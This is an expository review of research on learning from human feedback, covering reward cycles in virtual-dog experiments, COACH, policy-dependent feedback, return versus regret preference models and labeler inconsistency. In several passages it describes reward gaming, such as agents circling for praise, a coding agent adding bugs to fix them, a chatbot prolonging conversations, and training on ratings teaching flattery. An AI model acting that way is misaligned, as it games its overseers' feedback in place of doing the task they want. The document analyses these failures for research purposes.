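The owner could also break the loop by scolding the dog for each step away as strongly as they praise it for each step forward, or by rewarding it only when it reaches the house. But an owner who uses praise to mean "that was right" has no reason to do either, because a step towards the house is right however often the dog has taken it.

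### Praise as communication

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people create such loops. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a three-by-three grid. The dogs were supposed to follow a path around a garden to a house. Participants responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

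When the researchers joined these steps into routes, they found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive reward cycle. One six-step loop went up the path, through the garden and back to the start, and earned an average of 1.20 points. The participants also seem to have understood what they were offering, because the main analysis counted a loop through the garden only if the participant had separately judged that a dog would prefer that mix of punishments and rewards to nothing.

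Nobody in this experiment saw a dog exploit a loop, so participants had no chance to correct their feedback. In a later experiment, 180 people each taught one of six learning algorithms over ten sessions. Four of the algorithms maximized reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to enter the house. The four reward maximizers went back and forth collecting praise, and their trainers did not reduce the rewards more than the other trainers did. The results were much the same when another 180 people trained dogs that never took random exploratory steps.

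All six reward-maximizing algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded the arrival heavily and punished backward steps. The failure therefore came from combining these algorithms with the way people teach.

An algorithm that treats praise as evidence avoids the loop because repeated praise soon has nothing to add. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe a simple version called Advise. If a trainer's label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the algorithm chooses that action with probability:

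C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives 80%, two give 94% and five give 99.9%. After that, further praise makes almost no difference.

However, people do not all use rewards and punishments in the same way. Of the 39 participants in the first experiment, 15 mostly rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking the wrong way. An algorithm that assumed everyone was judging actions would misinterpret the second group's feedback, so even if feedback is treated as communication, its meaning still has to be worked out.

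People also interpret punishment this way when they think about its effect on others. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Positive bias, hints and tapering

The Sophie's Kitchen study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, is the usual source for the claim that trainers favour praise. Its 18 participants taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, and on average 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. If every reward were +1 or −1, the average would be about +0.4, so a reward-maximizing robot could collect more reward by continuing to act.

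The researchers suggested that people wanted to encourage the robot or gave up on criticism because it had no visible effect. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) reports that Knox and Stone later confirmed this positive bias. But when Ho and colleagues showed participants every possible step once, the participants used reward and punishment about equally, with an average of −0.03. The bias therefore seems to depend on what the agent does and how it reacts.

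Some participants in Sophie's Kitchen used rewards as hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a suggestion to use it next. The algorithm credited the reward to what the robot had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal report in a companion paper, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, that the robot learned significantly better on several measures once they modified it to accept guidance. Bignold and colleagues found that people who recommended actions gave more accurate advice, and gave it for longer, than people who scored past actions. Each group had only ten people, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

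The evidence that feedback tapers off is also mixed. Cobot's two most dedicated trainers gave less feedback once it had learned their preferences, but they may have lost interest. In Sophie's Kitchen, feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they had realized that their rewards were helping, even though the robot did not react immediately.

Ho and colleagues provide a better test, because their participants had to respond to every step. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 points a day but still averaged about 0.43 on the twelfth day. The six-step loop then earned an average of 0.19 points, not significantly different from zero. In a similar experiment with only two perfect days,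 the loop earned 0.67. Tapering praise can eventually remove the gain from a loop, but it did so slowly in these experiments.

### The same step after different histories

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour. The researchers asked Mechanical Turk participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Before training, they told participants that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe but roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

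Each participant watched three episodes and after every step gave feedback from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script, behaving according to its description in the first two episodes and always taking the alright route in the third. The researchers compared feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
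| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it was not. The difference between the groups that had seen bad and alright behaviour is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of people. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants, but their test statistics would fit roughly 15 to 20 per group. A sample that small could easily exaggerate the difference, though a difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance. The alright and good groups did not differ significantly.

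Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback. TAMER's model can't represent it, because it learns a single expected score for each action in each state. If a trainer praises a mediocre move on Monday and criticizes the same move on Friday, the model can't distinguish the change from inconsistency, even if the agent's progress fully explains it.

### The advantage function and COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

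A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if its policy also chooses the action in state s. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse action a is than what the agent would normally do.

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of about +4. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about −4. The advantage function also predicts tapering, because the best action's advantage shrinks as the agent takes it more often. If the agent chooses equally between the worst and best actions, V is 6 and the best action has an advantage of +4. If it takes the best action 90% of the time and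 the worst action otherwise, V is 9.2 and the advantage is 0.8. The advantage reaches zero when the agent always takes the best action.

The virtual-dog results only partly fit this account. When the dog repeated its alright behaviour, the advantage was about zero, but people gave it feedback of −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog with the target behaviour as well as with its past, or losing patience with a mistake they had already criticized twice. The experiment is good evidence that the agent's history affects feedback, but weaker evidence that people calculate anything like an advantage.

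COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the idea to simplify a common type of algorithm. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person:

change in policy settings = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

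Praise makes the recent action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. With a learning rate of 1 and feedback of +1, a standard version of the update raises the probability of the praised action from 50% to 73%. The agent never adds up future praise, so it has no incentive to walk in circles for more. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the advantage.

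The researchers tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for human reaction time, the algorithm applied each piece of feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also spread some of the credit over earlier actions. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that required combining simpler behaviours.

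In one case, TAMER failed after the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still, then later gave a single reward for the same action. The single reward made the robot move, because TAMER treated it as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth, and that estimate fell below the one for moving forward. With COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the action.

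This comparison is weak evidence that COACH is better in general, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew which teaching strategies COACH could use. Zhang and colleagues note that, in tests with simulated feedback, the convergence of such algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's interpretation of it. They add that real feedback may vary between tasks and trainers and that instructions can change it.

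*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. The agent learned tasks in Minecraft from raw pixels with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. The method no longer needed hand-built image features, but a person still had to watch the agent as it learned.

### Feedback in words and the wish to shape an AI

Teachers also adapt to the learner when they can write whatever they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Of the 1,040 messages, 63% included evaluation ("good job"), 34% included description ("yellow is bad") and 6% included instruction about what the learner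 should have done. Some messages included more than one type.

Teachers started with more description and moved towards evaluation as the learners improved. The trend reversed when learners scored badly in the sixth round, which suggests that teachers were responding to performance and not just to the passage of time. This pattern differs from tapering, perhaps because teachers with an open text box keep commenting after they run out of things to explain, while Cobot's users could stay silent.

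People may also change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who believed they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. The change persisted after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained the AI.

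This shows that people can change their behaviour when they know a machine will learn from it. It is not another test of policy-dependent feedback, because the participants were making choices about their own money rather than rating an agent. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations, an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt to gain from the trained system. A chatbot user with the second motive might give a useful answer a low rating because they want future answers to be different.

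### What comparisons remove

Most human feedback for language models has come as comparisons, which largely remove a shifting baseline. Suppose a labeler scores an answer by its quality minus the quality they have come to expect. An answer of quality 6 gets +2 from a labeler who expects 4, and −2 from one who expects 8. If each labeler compares it with an answer of quality 5, both prefer it by one point:

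(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1 and (6 − 8) − (5 − 8) = 1

This works if the labeler applies the same expectation to both answers. It fails if a run of good answers also changes what the labeler pays attention to. For example, the labeler may give more weight to style because the facts are usually right.

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward scale undefined, which can create reward cycles. Suppose people compare equal-length clips of a robot moving, and a reward model scores every step. Adding one point to every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the model fits the comparisons just as well. But an agent that decides when to finish could then get more reward by repeating a loop than by finishing. This assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. If they judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available, the learned scores mean something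 different.

### User ratings and repeated rounds

A thumbs up on a single answer depends on the quality the user has come to expect. Users get used to a product's quality over months, so an answer that impressed them in January may disappoint them in June. A reward model trained on both months' ratings without their dates will treat the change in expectations as disagreement about quality.

Tapering makes these ratings harder to interpret. In an invented example, a chatbot improves from 80% to 90% satisfactory answers, but satisfied users become less likely to click:

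| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfactory answers per 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| Share of these that get a thumbs up | 10% | 2% |
| Unsatisfactory answers per 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Share of these that get a thumbs down | 20% | 20% |
| Positive share of all ratings | 67% | 47% |

The chatbot's ratings have fallen even though it has improved, because the baseline users judge it against has moved. Cobot's average reward may have fallen for the same reason. Companies that train on such ratings also risk teaching a system to flatter its users, which is a separate problem.

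With professional labelers, the effect depends on how a company collects feedback in each round. If labelers score answers from 1 to 7, their standards may rise as the model improves, although detailed instructions with examples of each score could limit this. If they compare answers from the same round, changes in their standards mostly cancel out, but the comparisons do not directly show how much better the new answers are than the old ones. Including some of the previous model's answers in each new round would let labelers compare the two directly.

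Reusing old scores causes a related problem. Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH stores feedback and trains on it again later. It corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take each action, but not for the possibility that the trainer would now score the action differently. For this reason, old comparisons are safer to reuse than old scores, provided people's preferences have not changed.

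### Evidence from InstructGPT

Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which is direct evidence against the broadest version of the claim, that maximizing human feedback leads a system astray. Each training episode ended after one answer, so the model could not fail as the dogs did, by returning to an earlier state and collecting the same praise again.

Longer tasks make such loops possible again. If a coding agent earned approval for every bug it fixed, it could gain by introducing bugs and then fixing them. If a chatbot were rewarded for the total number of thumbs-up in a conversation, it could gain by spreading one answer over five messages. Rewarding only the finished result removes these loops, but gives the system less information about which steps helped. These are predictions from the structure of the reward, and InstructGPT can't test them because each of its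 episodes is a single answer.

InstructGPT's results are less informative about whether labelers' baseline moves, because Ouyang and colleagues' test with new labelers did not check whether the same answer would score differently after a run of weak or strong ones. A language-model version of the virtual-dog experiment could check this. Each labeler would see ten weak, ten middling or ten strong answers, then the same test answer. Some labelers would score the test answer on its own, and others would compare it with a fixed alternative. If the virtual-dog finding transfers, the earlier answers should affect the scores much more than they affect the comparisons.

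### The claim about people

The claim that people use praise and criticism to communicate will probably hold for many users and labelers of large models. Trainers did this with several kinds of feedback, and they kept doing it even when it stopped them from teaching the task. The main weakness of the evidence is that the studies are less independent than they look. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported early versions of some of the reward-cycle data, and Mark Ho also co-authored the virtual-dog, chat and punishment studies. The reward-cycle, virtual-dog and chat experiments all recruited participants through Mechanical Turk.

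Policy-dependent feedback is likely to carry over to users who rate one product over a long period. It is less likely to matter for labelers who see answers from several unnamed models, since they may have no particular learner in mind. Tapering should also be more common among users than among labelers, because companies pay labelers to keep responding. Positive bias is the least safe of the three to assume, because it disappeared when people judged every possible step.

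### The claim about algorithms

The warning against adding up praise applies to any system that can earn approval repeatedly for intermediate steps, including a very capable one. In the dog experiments, model-based algorithms, which plan ahead, learned the whole task less successfully than model-free ones, which learn by trial and error. A system that is better at maximizing reward may therefore be better at finding the loop. The warning matters little when each episode has one answer and one score.

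There is much less reason to expect COACH itself to transfer, because it needs a person who watches the learner and responds as it changes. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, a reward model supplied the feedback. But common RLHF methods already include COACH's central step, which is subtracting expected performance from actual performance. The algorithm that trained InstructGPT estimates the expected score for a prompt and reinforces answers that score higher. Software can do this consistently across millions of answers, as long as the reward model has learned how good the answers are rather than how good people expected them to be.

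## What people compare when they choose between two behaviours

Comparisons mostly avoid the shifting baseline that affects scores, but it is still unclear what people are comparing. Someone who watches two clips of an agent and picks one might be judging what the agent gained in the clip, how well it played or where it ended up. The designer of a reward model has to assume one of these, and a wrong assumption can give the agent the wrong goal. In grid worlds, the usual assumption describes people poorly. The choice of assumption matters much less for language models that give one answer at a time, but it could matter again for agents that work on long tasks.

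### Partial return and regret

A preference model is a formula giving the probability that a person prefers one behaviour to another. Nearly all work on human feedback uses the same logistic formula as InstructGPT's reward model, with f here in place of that model's score:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B)))

The formula does not specify what f measures. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two candidates.

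Partial return is the total reward the agent collects during the clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge clips this way, and most later researchers did the same. Regret is how far the clip falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best possible total from the start − (reward in the clip + best possible total from the end)

This version applies when actions have predictable results. In terms of the advantage function, regret is the sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available.

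Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts 6 moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. Each clip shows three moves.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent does | Walks away from the goal and takes a coin | Walks straight towards the goal |
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 9 moves | 3 moves |
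| Best possible total from there | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

A person who judges by partial return chooses clip A with probability 0.73, because its return is 1 point higher. A person who judges by regret chooses clip B with probability 0.99, because its regret is 5 points lower. If people choose B and the learning algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it can fit their choice only through the rewards it assigns to what happens inside the clips, so it might assign a negative reward to coins.

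### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. The van lost 1 point per move on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. Coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. The researchers described the points as dollars and let participants drive the van on practice maps. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

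The researchers recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. These exclusions were reasonable for studying people who understood the game, but the results describe only about a third of the participants.

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual answer. A lower loss means a better fit. They fitted each model's scale on part of the data and tested the model on the rest. The last column below converts the loss back into a typical value of p.

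| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret's improvement over guessing was about 1.6 times as large as partial return's, but neither predicted individual answers well. This is partly because participants could answer that two clips were equally good, and a model of this kind can't do better than 50% on those answers.

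The weighted mix used weights fitted to the data for the starting position, the reward in the clip and the final position. The final position counted almost as much as the reward (0.94 to 1). The starting position counted about half as much as it would if people judged purely by regret. Participants apparently cared where the van ended up, and only partly allowed for where it had started.

The gap between the models is probably larger here than it would be for ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. The study also used only one map. If any two answers by the same person correlated at 0.1, the 1,812 preferences would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones.

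The researchers then split the human preferences into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each and worked out the best policy for it. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. Both models always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 or more preferences, but with roughly 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the other.

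In these results, partial return did well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it, so the choice of model can affect more than how many labels a researcher needs. In their first batch of 1,437 preferences, agents trained with the regret model scored 0.999, while those trained with partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random play. The researchers then added several kinds of comparison, including some in which a clip ended early because the van had reached the destination or hit a sheep. When they removed only the comparisons with early endings from the full dataset, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

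### Whether answers reveal the goal

The failure has a mathematical explanation. Suppose someone follows a preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of clips as many times as we like. The model is identifiable if their answers are always enough to work out which policies are best. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable and that partial return is not.

In one of their counterexamples, a safe action is worth 0 points, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is worth taking because it gains 0.5 points on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 points on average. But someone who judges by partial return, and never makes a mistake, ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it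 lost, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

Another counterexample explains the −12.7 by showing that comparisons between clips of equal length leave the zero point of the reward scale undefined. If the learned reward adds 1 point per step instead of subtracting 1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons with early endings fix the zero point because the researchers set the reward after the end to zero. This assumes that people consider the time after the end to be worth nothing, which may not be true of someone who wants the van back for another delivery.

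Identifiability shows how useful people's answers would be if they followed a model, not whether they do. The researchers also ran simulations in which software answered according to each model on 100 random maps. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000, the numbers were 96 and 91. When the learning algorithm assumed the wrong model, assuming partial return did less harm than assuming regret. So even if regret describes people better on average, partial return may be the safer assumption when nobody knows which model a particular group follows.

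### Finished answers to the same prompt

Two clips can differ in regret because of where they start, what the agent earns and where they end. If both start from the same position, the starting positions cancel out. If both continue to the end of the task, the final positions are both worth zero because there is nothing left to earn. When both conditions hold and luck doesn't affect the results, only the difference in return remains, so the two models give the same probability.

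In the earlier example, both clips started 6 moves from the goal, and the models disagreed only because the clips stopped in different places. If the agent plays perfectly from where each clip stopped, clip A ends with −2 − 9 + 50 = 39 points and clip B with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44, so clip B is now 5 points better by either measure.

InstructGPT's labelers compared finished answers to the same prompt, and its training treated each answer as a complete task, so it makes no difference whether labelers judge by return or regret. The finding about people may well hold for labelers too, but accounting for it would not change the trained model.

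However, a conversation usually continues after an answer. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) point out that developers train chatbots for long conversations but treat each response as a separate task. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, so later turns don't count. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, as most researchers assume.

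Suppose a user asks a vague legal question. A general answer is worth 6 points. Asking which country the user lives in is worth nothing immediately, but it leads to an answer worth 9. A labeler who considers only the immediate response prefers the general answer by 6 points. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the clarifying question by 3, because choosing the general answer means missing the better one.

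If labelers judge by regret, the scores already account for the rest of the conversation. The clarifying question scores 0 and the general answer −3, so a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring response on each turn correctly asks the question without planning ahead. The training procedure stays the same, but in this interpretation the reward model has learned an advantage function, so ignoring later turns does no harm.

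This is an attractive explanation of why a questionable assumption has worked so well. But software that judged by regret generated all the preferences in the paper's experiments, so they are not evidence that human labelers think ahead. A labeler in a hurry might choose the response that looks more complete.

The interpretation matters if a company trains a chatbot to maximize its total score over a conversation. This would work if the scores were perfect, because the best response on each turn would score 0 and every other response would score less. But if errors raised the best responses to 0.1, the chatbot could increase its total by never ending the conversation. Knox and colleagues found this pattern in 90 small grid worlds. An agent that treated the advantage as a reward avoided finishing when it could earn a positive total by going round a loop. If every loop had a negative total,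 the agent tended to finish even when continuing would have been better.

### Agents judged on parts of long tasks

An agent that works on a software project for several hours produces a record too long for most people to compare with another. Companies could show labelers excerpts instead. But excerpts can start at different points and stop before the work is done, so ranking them by return can again give a different order from ranking them by regret.

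Two more clips from the grid world, C and D, have no coins. In clip C, the agent starts 2 moves from the goal and wanders off until it is 5 moves away. In clip D, it starts 12 moves away and walks straight towards the goal until it is 9 moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −3. Clip D is better by 6 points of regret because the agent made no mistakes, but the agent in clip C ends closer to the goal. The equivalent in software would be careless work on a nearly finished program and excellent work on a new one.

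In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) suggest instead that people judge an excerpt by adding its reward to a rough estimate of how well the agent would do if it kept playing the same way. They object to regret because people may not know what the best possible play looks like. This is a serious objection for frontier systems, which may be better at a task than the person judging them. Someone who has just watched an agent can more easily guess how it will carry on.

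However, this model leaves out the starting position. If the agent plays perfectly after each clip, clip C is worth −3 + 45 = 42 and clip D is worth −3 + 41 = 38, so under this model people would choose C, the clip with the mistakes. The delivery participants gave the starting position about half its full weight, which would make the clips almost equal, at 18 and 19. A company with thousands of such comparisons could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which agent was better, depending on its preference model.

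The algorithm in *SP3O* learns from comparisons of short segments without a separate reward model. Assmus and colleagues report that it beat other algorithms in most tests on simulated robots and language-model fine-tuning, and that its lead grew as tasks got longer. Results were worse when segments were too short or too long. These experiments compare training algorithms, so they don't show how people judge segments.

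There is little evidence on how people compare the behaviour of frontier agents, partly because training on such comparisons is new. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wrote in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* in April 2026 that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn interactions in training. The concern about excerpts therefore rests mostly on mathematics and on results from grid worlds. To test it, researchers could take excerpts from early and late in a coding agent's work, ask programmers to compare them, and see whether visible progress, final position or decision quality best predicted their choices.

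Showing labelers the whole task doesn't completely solve the problem, because luck can still affect the outcome. Suppose one agent deletes old files without a backup and nothing goes wrong, while another makes a backup first and takes slightly longer. A company that trains only on outcomes would reward the first agent because it finished sooner, even though making the backup may have been the better decision.

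### Changing how people judge

Researchers can try to get people's choices to fit the model instead of looking for a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed participants the return or regret of each clip, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed the wording of the question. The control groups in the training and wording experiments answered "Which path do you prefer?"

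The table gives the percentage of answers in which people chose the clip with the higher return, and the percentage in which they chose the clip with the lower regret.

| Change | Target | People per group | Control group | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the number | Return | about 40 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Regret | about 40 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
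| Train people | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Ask which path "has better immediate outcomes" | Return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Ask which path "reflects better decision-making" | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number had large effects, even though the researchers never told participants to use it. But this is only a proof of concept, because nobody would need human feedback if they already knew the true reward. Training is more practical. Changing the question is the easiest option, but it had only a moderate effect for return and essentially none for regret.

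The control groups also test the 2022 finding again. In all of them, the regret rule matched more answers than the return rule, usually by about 15 percentage points. This is encouraging, though many of the same researchers ran both studies and used the same map.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then checked whether the training carried over to a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in partial return carried over, with agreement at 86.3% compared with 60.0% in the control group, but training in regret did not (72.6% compared with 72.9%).

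The researchers suspect that participants were tired. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught, yet they agreed more with the rule they had learned. Training may also have had less to change because people already judged partly by regret, though 73% leaves plenty of room for improvement and the same training had raised agreement in the original game.

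With ten people per group, the smaller differences are uncertain. The significance tests treated a person's 50 answers as independent. If two answers by the same person correlated at 0.1, the 500 answers in each group would be equivalent to about 85 independent ones. The effects of training in partial return would probably still be significant, but the 7-point effect of training in regret and the 10-point effect of changing the question might not be. The researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group in the training experiment but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the people left in the two groups may not have been comparable.

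Closer agreement with a model didn't always produce better agents. In the original game, people trained in partial return gave answers that fitted that model much better than the control group's did, but agents trained on those answers still performed poorly. As in the 2022 experiment, the data had too few comparisons with early endings, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the results. In the spaceship game, by contrast, training people in regret didn't improve agreement with the model, but their answers produced near-optimal agents more often.

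AI companies give labelers long written instructions, which influence their judgments whether or not the companies intend it. The delivery experiments suggest that a few words in a question can make some difference, but that changing people's judgments substantially takes practice and feedback. A company that wants labelers to consider how an excerpt of an agent's work affects the rest of the project probably can't rely on one sentence in the guidelines. It should also test labelers on the kind of work they will judge, since success on training examples may not carry over. Whether labelers have any preference before someone asks them for one is a harder question.

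### Objections to the logistic curve

Models of preference usually put either return or regret into the same logistic formula, which could itself be wrong. Knox and colleagues defend the formula as a common model of choice in economics and psychology, where researchers call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Its common use is a reason to try it first, but isn't evidence that it describes how people compare clips.

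The formula estimates how much better one behaviour is from how consistently people choose it. This could be misleading if people choose inconsistently for some reason other than the behaviours being close in quality. Suppose 60% of labelers strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The logistic formula gives short answers a lead of only 0.4, the same as if every labeler found the two almost equally good and chose the short one 60% of the time.

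The exact shape of the curve also affects the results. Under the logistic curve, the gap between two behaviours is about 4.2 times as large when 99% of people agree as when 75% do. If people's errors followed a bell curve instead, it would be about 3.4 times as large. This problem directly affects the method in *SP3O*, which asks several evaluators about the same pair and converts the split in their votes into a difference in value. Nine votes out of ten give a difference of 2.2, while ten out of ten would give an infinite one unless the researchers set a limit.

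In the earlier gamble, partial return with logistic errors can in principle distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9 by how often people make mistakes. They would mistakenly prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. No realistic dataset could measure this difference. Knox and colleagues argue that a method shouldn't have to rely on people making mistakes in such a specific pattern.

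The case for regret depends less on the curve. The proof that regret is identifiable requires only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each clip equally often when the two have equal regret. The percentages in the table above were calculated without the curve, and regret still matched the control groups' answers better than return did.

Another possible correction is to assume that people sometimes answer at random. Christiano and colleagues set the probability of a random answer at 10%. In the delivery data, adding such a probability didn't improve the fit of any model. But the researchers had already excluded participants who seemed inattentive or confused, so this result is weak evidence about labelers in general.

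The shape of the curve hardly matters for deciding which of two answers is better, because any curve that rises with the difference in value gives the same order. It matters more for training a language model, because the reward model's scores determine how much a large improvement on one prompt can make up for a small loss on another, and how far the model drifts from its starting point before the penalty outweighs the gain. InstructGPT's results show that the logistic curve worked well enough for that system, but not that the differences between the reward model's scores were the right size.

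## Whether labels record stable preferences

Participants in the delivery game and the Tetris study knew which goal the researchers had set, but a labeler who compares two chatbot answers often has to decide what "helpful" or "harmful" means before choosing. When Anthropic collected labels for an early assistant, it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about both words, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). Some labelers may have no preference between the two answers, but the dataset still records a choice.

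### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and different questions

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labelers give non-attitudes too. Their clearest example is a person who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

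A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The score may depend on whether the answer seemed balanced or evasive to the person at the time.

Labelers can also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Even if both have stable preferences and label consistently, their labels measure different things.

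Repeating a question, rewording it or swapping the order of the two answers can help to tell these cases apart:

| | Same item again | Same item, reworded | Answers in swapped order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | Answer varies | Answer varies | Answer varies or follows position |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable if the context is the same | Often changes | May change |
| Different interpretation | Stable | Stable, unless the new wording settles the meaning | Stable |
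| Settled preference | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The tests can't reliably separate the last two rows. To tell them apart, researchers have to interview labelers about what they thought the question meant, or check whether particular items work differently in different groups.

Repeated comparisons also give a rough limit on guessing. If a labeler picks at random on a share g of comparisons and is perfectly stable on the rest, their two choices on a repeated comparison match with probability 1 − g/2, because random picks match half the time. A labeler whose choices match on 90% of repeats could therefore be guessing on as many as 20% of comparisons. But a labeler who always picks the left-hand answer when unsure would match every time, so detecting this habit requires swapping the answers' positions.

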